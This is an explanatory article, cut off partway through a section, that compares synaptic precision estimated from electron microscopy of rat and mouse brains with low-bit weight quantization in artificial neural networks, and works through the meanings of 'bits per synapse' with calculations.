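# How precise synapses are, compared with low-bit weights in artificial neural networks

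## Synaptic strength, weight precision and the meanings of "bits"

The precision of a synapse is how finely the brain can set, and keep, the strength of a single connection between two nerve cells. Estimates from electron microscope images of rat brain tissue put it at 4 to 5 bits, enough to distinguish about two dozen synapse sizes. The counterpart in an artificial neural network is the weight, the number that sets how strongly one unit drives another. Many of these networks, including large language models, still work when engineers cut each weight from 16 bits to 4 or fewer. The resemblance matters for estimating how much computing it would take to match a brain, but how far it holds depends a good deal on what "bits" means in each case.

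### Synapses and their strength

Neurons signal with spikes, brief voltage pulses of roughly constant height. A spike travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to terminals next to other neurons. There it may cause one or more vesicles, tiny packets of chemical, to empty into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and raises or lowers its voltage. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review comparing biological and artificial computing, puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 100 to 1,000 trillion. About four in five are excitatory, meaning they push the receiving neuron towards firing.

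In the cortex and hippocampus, excitatory synapses typically sit on dendritic spines. These are small thorn-like growths on the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives input. A spine has a thin neck and a bulbous head with a volume of about 0.01 to 0.8 cubic micrometres.

Synaptic strength is the average effect of one arriving spike on the receiving neuron. It is defined as an average because neurotransmitter release is probabilistic, and many spikes release none. Measuring strength directly requires recording the same connection many times, while measuring size requires only a good enough image, so anatomists use the volume of the spine head as a stand-in for strength. This practice is well supported. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, note that spine size correlates with the number of receptors, the number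 of vesicles ready for release, the probability of release and the electrical effect of the synapse. Spine volume is still only a correlate of strength, so every figure derived from it is an indirect estimate.

A synapse's strength changes with experience. When the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one, the synapse tends to strengthen, and when the order is reversed, it tends to weaken. Neuroscientists call a lasting increase in strength long-term potentiation and a lasting decrease long-term depression. Spines swell with potentiation, which is one reason to think that their sizes record past activity.

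### Weights and quantization

An artificial neuron is far simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error. Positive weights correspond to excitatory synapses and negative weights to inhibitory ones.

A bit has two possible states, so b bits can label at most 2^b different values, which is 16 for 4 bits and 65,536 for 16 bits. Formats with the same number of bits can space those values differently along the number line. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which packs the values more densely near zero. The 64-bit format common in scientific computing has 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significant digits.

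Quantization rounds each number to the nearest of a small set of allowed values. Suppose a layer of a network contains the weight 0.3137 and the layer's largest weight has magnitude 0.84. The usual 16-bit floating-point format stores 0.3137 as 0.31372, a negligible error. A simple 4-bit scheme uses evenly spaced steps of 0.84/7 = 0.12, with whole-number codes from −7 to 7 and one code unused. Since 0.3137/0.12 is about 2.6, the weight gets code 3, and the network computes with 3 × 0.12 = 0.36.

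The crudest scheme here allows only −1, 0 and 1, times a common scale. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides each weight by the average magnitude, rounds to the nearest whole number and clips anything beyond ±1. Dividing the example weight, 0.3137, by an average magnitude of 0.42 gives about 0.75, which rounds to 1 and stands for 0.42. Such models are called "1.58-bit" because three values take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

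| Original weight | 16-bit floating point | 4 bits (code, value) | Three values (code, value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3137 | 0.31372 | 3, 0.36 | 1, 0.42 |
| 0.2000 | 0.19995 | 2, 0.24 | 0, 0 |
| −0.8400 | −0.83984 | −7, −0.84 | −1, −0.42 |

With only three values allowed, one of these weights becomes zero and another loses half its size. Language models that Ma and colleagues trained under this rule still matched 16-bit models of the same size, from about 3 billion weights upwards.

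### Four meanings of "bits per synapse"

Suppose the synapses in a patch of tissue come in four sizes that an observer can reliably tell apart. Half of them are the smallest size, a quarter are the next size up, and an eighth are each of the two largest sizes. How many bits does a synapse hold?

One answer is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sizes, here log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Bartol and colleagues get 4.7 bits this way, from 26 sizes. The number of sizes depends on the range between the smallest and largest synapse and on how small a difference is still meaningful, but not on how often each size occurs.

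Entropy does take frequency into account, because Claude Shannon's formula, H = Σ p · log₂(1/p), weights each size by its share p of the population. In the imagined tissue it gives ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Entropy equals the logarithm of the number of sizes when all sizes are equally common, and is lower otherwise. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) report 24 distinguishable sizes in one piece of rat hippocampus, which is 4.59 bits by count, and an entropy of 4.1 bits for the sizes actually found there.

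The entropy of a continuous quantity has a definite value only once someone chooses the smallest difference that counts, and each halving of that difference adds about one bit. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, fitted smooth curves to spine data from several mammals and found 2 to 3 bits for volume and surface area, with the resolution set by an assumed level of molecular noise. Their lower figure does not contradict the 4.1-bit estimate, because the two calculations use different resolutions.

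The other problem is that entropy measures variety, which need not reflect memory. Purely random sizes would have very high entropy, and Karbowski and Urban conclude that spine sizes are almost as random as their average size permits. Connecting sizes with the past requires evidence that the same history leads to the same size. Bartol's and Samavat's groups both get this evidence from same-axon pairs, which are two synapses that one axon makes on one dendrite. The two synapses presumably share a history of activity.

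A third quantity, storage capacity, is the information per weight that a network can store and later retrieve. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could trivially read out the full logarithm of the number of states. A brain instead has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons, each of which adds up thousands of inputs, so much of the information in individual synaptic strengths may never be retrieved.

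The 2 bits in the imagined tissue are an upper limit on the information its synaptic strengths can provide. The actual amount depends on the learning rule, how many neurons fire at once and the number of synapses. In the model analysed in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, a neuron with few synapses stores about the same information per synapse however many strength states each one has, at least up to the eight or so analysed. Combinations of synapses can also hold information. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) derives separate formulas for how much single connections, pairs and larger groups reveal about the stored data. Knoblauch and colleagues count the choice of where to grow a synapse as a separate form of storage, which measuring synapse sizes would not detect.

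Finally, the bit-width that a digital copy would need depends on what the copy is for. Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, simulated the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with almost 80,000 neurons and about 10,000 synapses per neuron. They replaced its 64-bit weights with draws from a few discrete values. This distorted the firing statistics unless the rounding preserved the mean and variance of each neuron's total input. Where neurons differed enough in how many inputs they received, the average weight could replace all the individual ones, so by that test the differences between individual synapses need no bits. But the weights in this model were random draws, the synapses never changed and the network had no task, so the individual weights stored nothing that rounding could destroy. A copy meant to preserve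 someone's memories would have to meet a much stricter standard.

Several of these quantities can be calculated exactly for three-valued language models. The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values, three, is 1.585 bits. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, note that the prevailing storage format packs five weights into a byte and uses 1.625 bits per weight once block sizes are taken into account. Zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights in the 29 models they examined, and a format that exploits this reduced storage to 1.485 bits per weight. That is almost exactly the entropy of weights with 51.5% zeros, if plus ones and minus ones are equally common. None of these numbers measures how much knowledge the model can retrieve per weight.

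The popular comparison between 4.7-bit synapses and 4-bit weights is therefore between different quantities: the logarithm of a count of synapse sizes, and a bit-width that is good enough for certain tasks. The comparison may still be informative, but the closeness of the two numbers proves little by itself.

### Steps and blur

A synapse could also be imprecise in two different ways. Its strength might change in discrete steps, so that only certain values exist, as with a quantized weight. Or it might vary continuously, with noise making nearby strengths indistinguishable. In that case the number of distinguishable levels is finite, even though the strength can take any value in its range. Without noise, a continuous strength could hold unlimited information, which Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives as a reason to find infinitely precise weights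 unrealistic.

The literature often conflates limited precision with discrete steps. Musat cites the estimates of 4 to 5 bits alongside experimental evidence that the brain stores information in quantized form. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, writes that synaptic strength is quantized in the brain just as in 4-bit hardware, with only the number of states open to debate. The microscope estimates do not support discrete steps. Bartol and colleagues covered a continuous range of sizes with overlapping bell curves, and Samavat and colleagues warn that their 24 bins are conceptually different from peaks in the distribution of sizes. Evidence for discrete steps has to come from other work, such as the few experiments cited in *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* in which plasticity looked like an all-or-none switch. A mixture is also possible. Dorkenwald, Turner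 and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, describe the sizes of one class of synapse in mouse visual cortex as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part.

A stepped synapse can correct small disturbances because its strength settles back to its step, while a continuous one keeps them and drifts. However, averaging over many synapses can make up for blur but not for rounding. A hundred blurred synapses with a target strength of 0.3137 will average close to 0.3137, but a hundred copies of that weight rounded to 0.36 will average 0.36.

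Precision also differs from accuracy. Same-axon pairs show how reproducibly a given history sets synaptic size, but the two synapses in a pair can closely match each other while both are far from the strength that would serve the animal best.

### Precision in use and precision in learning

A synapse may store its strength more precisely than it can transmit it at any one moment. Bartol and colleagues use a simple model in which each spike either causes release or does not. In this model, if a synapse releases neurotransmitter on a tenth of spikes, the standard deviation of its response to one spike is √(0.9/0.1) = 3 times the mean. A single response therefore carries almost no information about the stored strength, and estimating that strength requires averaging over many spikes or many synapses.

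Dorkenwald and colleagues remark that continuously variable strengths, the usual choice in network models, let learning accumulate arbitrarily small changes. Coarse steps can erase these changes. In the 4-bit example above, a weight at 0.36 that receives a correction of 0.01 becomes 0.37 and rounds back to 0.36. Even a thousand such corrections would leave it unchanged if each were rounded immediately. If the training program also keeps a finer copy of the weight (a latent weight), the seventh correction brings the copy to 0.43 and the coarse weight moves up to 0.48. The program can discard the copy after training.

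A synapse could do something similar with hidden state, meaning biochemical or structural variables that affect how it will change later but not its current strength. An estimate based on spine head volume would miss these variables.

### Two readings of a coarse synapse

On one reading, the coarseness of synapses reduces the memory and computation needed to match what the brain does. If synaptic strength is worth only 4 or 5 bits, and artificial networks also do well with about that many, then a synapse amounts to roughly half a byte of memory and a simple multiplication. A simulation that uses 32 or 64 bits per synapse would be wasting most of them. Olin-Ammentorp notes the similarity between 4-bit weights and the measured variability of synapses.

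The same review also gives reasons for the opposite reading. Olin-Ammentorp observes that the 4.7 bits describe only the shape of a spine and leave out the probability of release and local chemical gradients. Samavat and colleagues likewise allow that biochemical and structural mechanisms could add to their figure. On this view, the measured strength is only part of a larger system, in which hidden state tracks the small changes that learning needs and the large number of synapses compensates for errors in individual ones. A machine that copied only the coarse strengths would need extra weights, or extra variables behind every weight, to make up for the lost precision.

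The two readings disagree on questions that experiments and theory can address. One is how many extra coarse weights are needed to match a given number of fine ones. If few or none are needed, the reading that coarse weights are enough becomes more plausible. Another is whether a machine has to learn as the brain does or only reproduce what a brain has already learned. Hidden state matters a lot for learning, but perhaps hardly at all for reproducing what was learned.

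## Estimates of bits per synapse from electron microscopy

The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from 17 pairs of synapses in the brains of three rats. Bartol and colleagues wanted to know how tightly experience controls the size of a synapse. They describe the ideal experiment as stimulating two spines on one dendrite of a living animal in exactly the same way and then comparing them. Pairs of synapses that connect the same axon to the same dendrite come close to this without any intervention. Every spike in the axon reaches both synapses at almost the same moment, and the voltage around the two spines is nearly the same because they sit within a few micrometres of each other. If activity fixed the size of a synapse exactly, the two spine heads would have equal volumes, so any difference between them measures how imprecise the process is.

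### Seventeen pairs in the hippocampus

The tissue came from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of facts. Microscopists cut such tissue into very thin sections, photograph each one, and trace the outline of every cell across sections so that a computer can rebuild the shapes in three dimensions. In a block of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, Bartol and colleagues found 449 synapses and 287 spines that lay wholly inside the block. It contained only ten usable same-axon pairs, so they added seven from two other rats. They left out three more pairs, all from a single axon terminal connected to three neighbouring spines, because the middle spine was larger than the other two and the three may have been competing for supplies.

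For each pair they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. For example, volumes of 0.10 and 0.12 cubic micrometres have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so their CV is 0.09. The median CV over the 17 pairs was 0.083, which means that the larger head in a typical pair was about 18% bigger than the smaller one. Pairs of small spines matched as closely as pairs of large ones.

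For comparison, 127 pairs of spines shared an axon but sat on different dendrites. Their median CV was 0.39, so one head was typically more than twice the size of the other, and they matched no better than spines paired at random. Bartol and colleagues put the odds of 17 random pairs matching as well as the 17 pairs that shared both an axon and a dendrite at one in 5,000. The sample is very small, but the close match is unlikely to be due to chance.

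The cause of the match is less certain. In eight of the 17 pairs, the synapses shared an axon terminal as well as an axon, so they had a common stock of vesicles nearby. Bartol and colleagues suggest that vesicle supply may have influenced spine sizes in the excluded triplet. If it also influences sizes in ordinary pairs, some of the resemblance does not come from shared activity, and the process that turns activity into size is less precise than it appears. The process could also be more precise than it appears, because two synapses with slightly different histories would end up with different sizes even if the process were perfect. This is why the paper's title calls the result an upper bound on variability.

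### From a CV to 26 sizes

The spine heads in the pairs covered a 60-fold range of volume. To find how many sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues used the formula

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × CV × z)

The calculation places bell curves side by side along the range of sizes, each with a standard deviation of 8.3% of its mean (the CV). The number z is how many standard deviations each interval extends on either side of its curve's centre. If 69% of each curve has to fall inside its interval, z is 1.015. Each size is then larger than the one below it by 2 × CV × z = 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 0.169, or 16.9%. The number of sizes that fit in a 60-fold range is ln(60) / ln(1.169) = 4.094 / 0.156 = 26.3, and the base-2 logarithm of 26.3 gives 4.7 bits.

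The 69% threshold is a convention from psychophysics, the study of how well people detect faint signals. It means that an ideal observer who measured one spine head without error would assign it to the correct one of the 26 sizes 69% of the time, and would otherwise nearly always be off by one size. The threshold isn't based on any property of synapses, and stricter ones give fewer sizes. With a threshold of 76%, Bartol and colleagues get 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A threshold of 95% gives between 14 and 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

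The choice of threshold matters less once the calculation includes errors. An observer who is wrong 31% of the time gets less than the full 4.7 bits. If all 26 sizes were equally common, uncertainty about neighbouring sizes would remove about 1.2 bits, leaving 3.5. The 95% threshold gives fewer sizes, but errors remove only 0.3 bits, which also leaves about 3.5. This makes 3.5 bits a more stable summary of the measurements than 4.7.

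### The same tissue, sorted into bins

Samavat and colleagues reanalyzed the CA1 block with a method that doesn't rely on overlapping curves. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and started a bin with the smallest. They then added every head close enough in size to the smallest that the CV of the two was below 0.12, the median CV of the ten same-axon pairs in the block. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and they repeated the process until no heads remained. This produced 24 bins.

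To estimate the uncertainty in the number of bins, they repeated the analysis on thousands of artificial samples, each drawn at random from the original spines and pairs. The standard error was 5.4 bins, and the entropy of 4.1 bits had a standard error of 0.39 bits. The spines were spread somewhat unevenly across the bins, and the fullest bin held 36.

Samavat and colleagues say their method improves on the older one because it needs no arbitrary discrimination threshold, uses every spine rather than only those in pairs, and skips parts of the range that contain no spines. It is also less sensitive to outliers. An earlier study of CA1 found one very large spine head, of 0.55 cubic micrometres. Adding it to the sample raises the new method's count of sizes from 24 to 25, whereas the older method's count would rise from 26 to 39. About half of that larger increase comes from switching from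 the pairs to the whole sample. The 26 sizes covered only the 60-fold range found in the pairs, while the whole sample spans a 163-fold range, which by the older formula would already hold about 33 sizes.

The counts of 24 and 26 do not independently confirm each other, because they come from mostly the same tissue and overlapping sets of pairs, and use steps of nearly the same width. A CV of 0.12 between two heads means that one is 19% larger than the other, compared with 17% in the older calculation. Covering the full 163-fold range would take about 30 bins of that 19% width. The count is 24 because parts of the range were empty in a sample of 288. A larger sample would fill some of the gaps and raise the count, even if the precision of the synapses stayed the same.

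The two CVs, 0.083 and 0.12, are probably the same measurement calculated with different formulas for the standard deviation. One formula divides the summed squared deviations by the number of values before taking the square root, and the other divides by one less than that number. With only two values, the second formula gives a result √2, or about 1.41, times larger. Samavat and colleagues use the second formula, and 0.083 × 1.41 is 0.117, which rounds to 0.12.

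A more serious problem is that the median of many pairs tends to understate the scatter, because two values drawn from the same bell curve are often close together by chance. If a CV of 0.083 comes from the first version of the formula, and spine heads scatter around their target size in a bell curve, then the CV of that curve is about twice as large, roughly 0.17. Putting 0.17 into the formula of Bartol and colleagues gives about 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits, and allowing for the observer's errors lowers this to about 2.6 bits. Karbowski and Urban, whose method doesn't use pairs, estimate 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in rat hippocampus. The agreement may be accidental, because their figure depends on an assumed level of molecular noise, but it suggests that 4.7 bits is towards the high end of what these data can support.

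### Why 24 sizes are not 24 states

The binning procedure would produce a couple of dozen bins even if sizes varied smoothly and synapses had no preferred sizes. The bins depend on the width of the range, the threshold, and where the sampled spines happen to lie. The bin edges have no physical meaning, because each bin starts at the smallest spine not yet binned. Removing the smallest spine in the sample could therefore shift many of the edges above it. Two heads in adjacent bins may differ in size by only 1%, while two in the same bin can differ by nearly 19%.

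If spines had distinct size states, their sizes would cluster around certain values, with few in between. Samavat and colleagues note an apparent second peak near the 21st bin, besides the main one at the tenth. If the second peak is real, it suggests two broad groups of spines in CA1, not 24.

### How long a synapse would have to average

The close match within pairs is surprising because each synapse releases neurotransmitter at random, independently of its partner. Over a short period, one might release three times and the other not at all. For their sizes to agree, each synapse has to respond to an average over many spikes.

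Bartol and colleagues estimated how many. Suppose that each spike causes release with probability p. Over n spikes the expected number of releases is np and the variance is np(1 − p). The CV of the count is therefore √((1 − p)/(np)), and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

With p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, that is 0.9/(0.1 × 0.0069), or about 1,306 spikes.

| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
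|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52.2 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.68 minutes | 23.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.42 minutes | 5.8 seconds |

These are minimum times for a CV of 0.083, because the calculation counts only one source of noise. It leaves out the random opening of receptors and the small number of calcium channels, some of which the smallest spines may lack. Release probability also changes during a burst of spikes. It tends to rise at unreliable synapses, which would shorten the averaging time, and to fall at reliable ones, which would lengthen it. The result also depends on the square of the CV. If the true scatter is nearer 0.17, about 300 spikes would be enough at a release probability of 0.1, which would take five minutes at one spike per second.

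Something in the synapse has to keep a running total of its activity over minutes, even though each spike is brief. Bartol and colleagues propose the enzyme CaMKII, which accumulates the effects of calcium signals over minutes to hours and helps trigger the structural changes of long-term potentiation and depression. This running total would be a form of hidden synaptic state, so the same spine volume measurements that make synaptic strength look coarse also imply that the synapse has internal machinery they don't reveal.

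### A neighbouring region with far less precision

Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the bell-curve method to synapses in the dentate gyrus, where most of the input from the cortex to the hippocampus arrives. In two rats, they stimulated a bundle of input fibres in one hemisphere with rapid bursts of pulses and used the other hemisphere as a control. The stimulation strengthened the responses by 41% on average. Half an hour later, they preserved the tissue for microscopy.

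In the control hemispheres, ten same-axon pairs had a median CV of 0.46 and the spine heads covered a 73-fold range. The formula gives 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. In the potentiated hemispheres, eight pairs had a median CV of 0.26 and the range was 236-fold, which gives 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues later reanalysed these data with the binning method in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (2024), and added two rats whose tissue they preserved after two hours.

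| Tissue | Bell-curve method: sizes (bits) | Binning method: sizes (entropy in bits) |
|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 26 (4.7) | 24 (4.1) |
| Dentate gyrus, control at 30 minutes | 6.5 (2.7) | 5 (2.0) |
| Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after potentiation | 12.9 (3.7) | 10 (3.0) |
| Dentate gyrus, control at 2 hours | – | 6 (2.0) |
| Dentate gyrus, 2 hours after potentiation | – | 8 (2.7) |

The dentate data also support the explanation of the two CVs in CA1. For the control pairs, *A Mathematical Theory of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (Samavat, 2023) gives a median of 0.65, which is 0.46 times √2.

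Two conclusions suggested by the table need qualifying: that precision varies greatly between regions a fraction of a millimetre to a few millimetres apart, and that learning can raise it. When Bromer and colleagues paired unrelated control spines at random, the median CV was 0.46, the same as for same-axon pairs in the control tissue. The formula still gave 2.7 bits. It can't give zero, because it divides the range by the scatter, and even unrelated spines have a finite scatter. By the same formula, unrelated spines in CA1, with a CV of 0.39, would have 7 sizes and 2.8 bits.

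Samavat and colleagues write in their paper on CA1 that "there can be no information stored without precision". By that standard, the control pairs in the dentate gyrus provide no evidence that spine size records anything. They do not prove that it records nothing, because the two synapses in a pair may have had different activity. Bromer and colleagues point out that dentate neurons fire rarely and that their spikes spread poorly back into the dendrites, so two neighbouring synapses may have had less activity in common than a similar pair in CA1. If so, the large CV reflects that difference in activity and reveals little about how precisely each synapse responded to the activity it had.

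The effect of potentiation is also less certain than the doubling in the table suggests. Widening the range from 73-fold to 236-fold would by itself raise the count from 6.5 to 8.3. The rest of the increase depends on the drop in CV from 0.46 to 0.26, which was not statistically significant in a comparison of ten pairs with eight (p = 0.42). The reanalysis also found no significant difference among its four groups (p = 0.16). Before calculating the control medians, Samavat and colleagues removed the best-matched pair from each control group as an outlier, which tends to raise the control CVs and so widen the apparent gap.

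The change in spine head sizes is much clearer. Half an hour after stimulation, there were more very small heads and more very large ones, but the total synaptic area per micrometre of dendrite was unchanged. By two hours, some of the excess of small heads had gone and there were more large ones. It is still unclear whether potentiation also made the sizes more precise.

### Two kinds of synapse in visual cortex

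Dorkenwald and colleagues studied a much larger volume, 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres of a mouse's primary visual cortex. Software traced the cells, and people spent about 1,300 hours correcting its mistakes. The resulting map had 1,960 synapses among 334 pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in layer 2/3. Because they could identify both the sending and the receiving neuron, they could study dual connections as well as same-axon pairs on a single dendrite. They found 160 connections with exactly two synapses. The median distance between the two was 46.5 micrometres, and in some cases it was over 100, with the synapses on different branches.

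Two bell curves fit the logarithms of the spine volumes in this population much better than one. Earlier studies of cortex had used one, which means a single log-normal distribution of volumes. The first curve is centred on a volume of about 0.04 cubic micrometres and accounts for 77% of the synapses, and the second is centred on about 0.17 and accounts for 23%. The binary part of a synapse's size is which curve it belongs to, small or large, and the analog part is where it falls on that curve. The curves overlap, so a synapse in the small group can be bigger than one in the large group.

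Two curves can fit almost any lopsided distribution better than one, so a better fit with two is not proof of two kinds of synapse. A stronger test is whether the distribution has two peaks with a dip between them. For the 320 synapses in dual connections, the evidence for two peaks was only just significant (p = 0.0425). A reviewer of the paper by Dorkenwald and colleagues wrote that a distribution with two peaks "is still a 'continuum'", since synapses of every intermediate size exist.

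The dual connections are stronger evidence. According to the fitted model, both synapses were in the small group in 49.0% of connections, both were in the large group in 33.3%, and one was in each group in 17.7%. The partners' binary parts had a correlation of 0.637, measured by the phi coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated pairs and 1 for perfect agreement. Dorkenwald and colleagues detected no correlation after removing the binary part, so partners in the same group were not detectably more alike than any two members of that group. The binary correlation did not fade with distance, as phi was 0.534 for the nearer half of the pairs and 0.745 for the farther half.

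The correlation disappeared when the synapses came from different pairs of neurons, even if those pairs shared a sending or receiving cell. This rules out the explanation that some neurons simply make or receive larger synapses. The shared factor must be specific to the pair, as expected if the joint activity of the two neurons determined whether a synapse is small or large. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the analog part comes from the spontaneous size fluctuations that other researchers have observed in living spines.

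So far, these results, including the two-group model, describe only one class of connection in one layer of one mouse. When the researchers included all the excitatory synapses onto the same cells, most of which came from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the volume, the two peaks disappeared. The strong correlation also disappeared when they included all dual connections from this mixed population. The researchers think the unidentified axons belong to several types of neuron, each with its own distribution of synapse sizes, and that mixing these distributions blurs the peaks. This is plausible, but confirming it would require identifying the cells.

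### What two partners reveal about each other

The published percentages are enough to calculate the mutual information between the partners' binary parts, which is the number of bits one learns about one part by observing the other. The calculation compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two parts were unrelated.

Splitting the mixed cases evenly, a synapse in a dual connection is small with probability 0.490 + 0.177/2 = 0.5785 and large with probability 0.4215. If the partners were unrelated, both would be small in 33.5% of connections, both large in 17.8%, and one of each in 48.8%. The mutual information is

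0.490 × log₂(0.490/0.335) + 0.333 × log₂(0.333/0.178) + 0.177 × log₂(0.177/0.488)

The three terms are about 0.27, 0.30 and −0.26, which add up to 0.31 bits. The binary part has an entropy of 0.98 bits, so observing one partner removes roughly a third of the uncertainty about the other.

In the model, the partners share at most 0.31 bits, even when their exact volumes are compared, because the volumes are connected only through the binary parts. One synapse could store more than that, because both partners record their common history imperfectly and the errors in both reduce the match. For example, if each synapse copied one shared bit, equally likely to be "small" or "large", and made an error 10% of the time, phi would be 0.64, close to the measured value, but each synapse would carry 0.53 bits about the shared history.

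The calculation also leaves out information that only one synapse in a pair has. Dorkenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the analog part might reflect signals local to a small stretch of dendrite. Two distant synapses would not share those signals, so the variation would look like noise in a comparison between them even if it recorded something useful. As far as the model is right, the 0.31 bits means that synapse sizes in this population reflect some common cause, and that comparisons between partners provide no evidence for more than a two-way distinction.

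### Comparing the hippocampus with the cortex

The 4.7-bit and one-bit figures measure different quantities, so it is fairer to compare mutual information for both. In CA1, the typical size difference within same-axon pairs was about a fifth of the difference between unrelated spines, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms of the volumes follow a bell curve, that implies a correlation of about 0.96 between partners and a mutual information of about 1.8 bits. With only 17 pairs, the true value could easily be anywhere from one to three bits. Even so, the mutual information between partners is several times higher for the CA1 synapses than for the cortical ones.

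The difference in sample size cannot explain why the CA1 pairs matched more closely than the cortical pairs. The cortical study had almost ten times as many pairs, so a correlation of 0.96 in its analog part would have been obvious. Chance could have made the CA1 pairs look somewhat more alike than they are, but if they really matched only as well as cortical pairs, Bartol and colleagues would have been very unlikely to find such close agreement.

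Distance is a more plausible explanation. The CA1 partners were a few micrometres apart on the same stretch of dendrite, while most of the cortical ones were tens of micrometres apart. Even the "near" half of the cortical pairs includes synapses up to 46.5 micrometres from each other. *Differential role of pre- and postsynaptic neurons in the activity-dependent control*, which studied cultured slices from CA3, another part of the hippocampus, supports a role for location. Spines with the same sending neuron had more similar head volumes than other spines, but only when they were on the same branch.

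Both sets of results would make sense if activity across the whole of two neurons determines whether their synapses are small or large, while local signals on each branch set the finer differences in size. Neighbouring synapses would then match in both respects, and distant ones only in whether they are small or large. If so, much of the analog variation in cortex is stored information, and one bit would be far too low an estimate. But the dual connections in visual cortex remained strongly correlated at long distances, whereas the CA3 slices showed no such effect across branches, so this explanation requires at least some differences between regions.

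Brain region is therefore the other obvious explanation. In the dentate gyrus, same-axon pairs on one dendrite can match badly, and the CA1 data come from rats while the cortical data come from a mouse. In reply to the cortical findings, Samavat and colleagues make a good argument that the distant pairs are not comparable to their own and that the precision in visual cortex probably exceeds one bit. They also describe the paired synapses within each of the two cortical groups as highly correlated, but the data do not support this, since Dorkenwald and colleagues looked for that correlation and found none.

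Both studies also use spine volume as a stand-in for strength. Recordings from mouse neocortex, described in The Scientist's *A New Model of Synapse Strength*, support this on average, but two spine heads of equal volume could still differ in strength by more than 8%. Bartol and colleagues mention earlier measurements of release probability at pairs of contacts between cortical neurons. These were highly correlated, but they were ten times as variable as the spine volumes Bartol and colleagues measured. Some of that gap must come from noise in the recordings and from the difference in brain region. If some of it reflects real variation in strength, synapses have fewer distinguishable strengths than sizes.

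Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, report that individual transmission sites in mouse visual cortex are all-or-none. A synapse with several such sites could also change its strength in steps while the volume of its spine, the proxy for strength, looked continuous.

### Larger maps of mouse and human brains

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in 2025, introduced a far larger reconstruction than any of these studies had, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, compared with 3.2 million synapses in the volume that Dorkenwald and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the pair comparison at this scale yet. One obstacle is that software sometimes joins two different axons into one, which creates false pairs of synapses with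 unrelated sizes and makes synapses look less precise than they are. These errors can badly distort the rarest cases. In *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons at first seemed to have four or more synapses between them, but automatic checks attributed about 97% of these pairs to such errors.

Studies of human tissue have so far measured the distribution of synapse sizes but have not tested their precision. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) examined the human entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, and found that the areas of excitatory synapses followed a single log-normal curve, as most earlier work on animal cortex had found. This is not evidence against two groups of synapses, because the sample mixed many types of connection, and the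 two peaks seen in the mouse also disappeared when types were mixed.

The most informative analysis would select pairs of synapses from the same axon, a few micrometres apart, between cortical neurons of known types, and check whether their analog parts agree. If they do, cortical synapses record local history more finely than the distant pairs suggest. If only the binary parts agree, the precision found in CA1 would seem specific to that region, and 4 or 5 bits would be a poor estimate for cortical synapses.

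## Steps and drift in single synapses observed over time

An electron microscope image shows each synapse at only one moment, so researchers have to measure the same synapse repeatedly to find out whether its strength changes in steps or drifts from day to day. Electrical recordings can detect a change in strength as it happens, but recordings of single synapses rarely last more than an hour (Wiegert and Oertner, 2013, *Long-term depression triggers the selective elimination of weakly integrated synapses*). Imaging can follow a synapse for days or weeks, but it usually measures size rather than strength. Most evidence for steps therefore covers minutes, while most evidence for drift covers days.

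### Sudden jumps in electrical recordings

Much of the work on steps concerns connections from CA3 to CA1 in the hippocampus. A CA3 neuron typically makes only one synapse on a given CA1 neuron, so a recording from a single axon probably measures a single synapse. In early recordings of this kind, potentiation appeared as an all-or-none jump, with a different threshold at each synapse.

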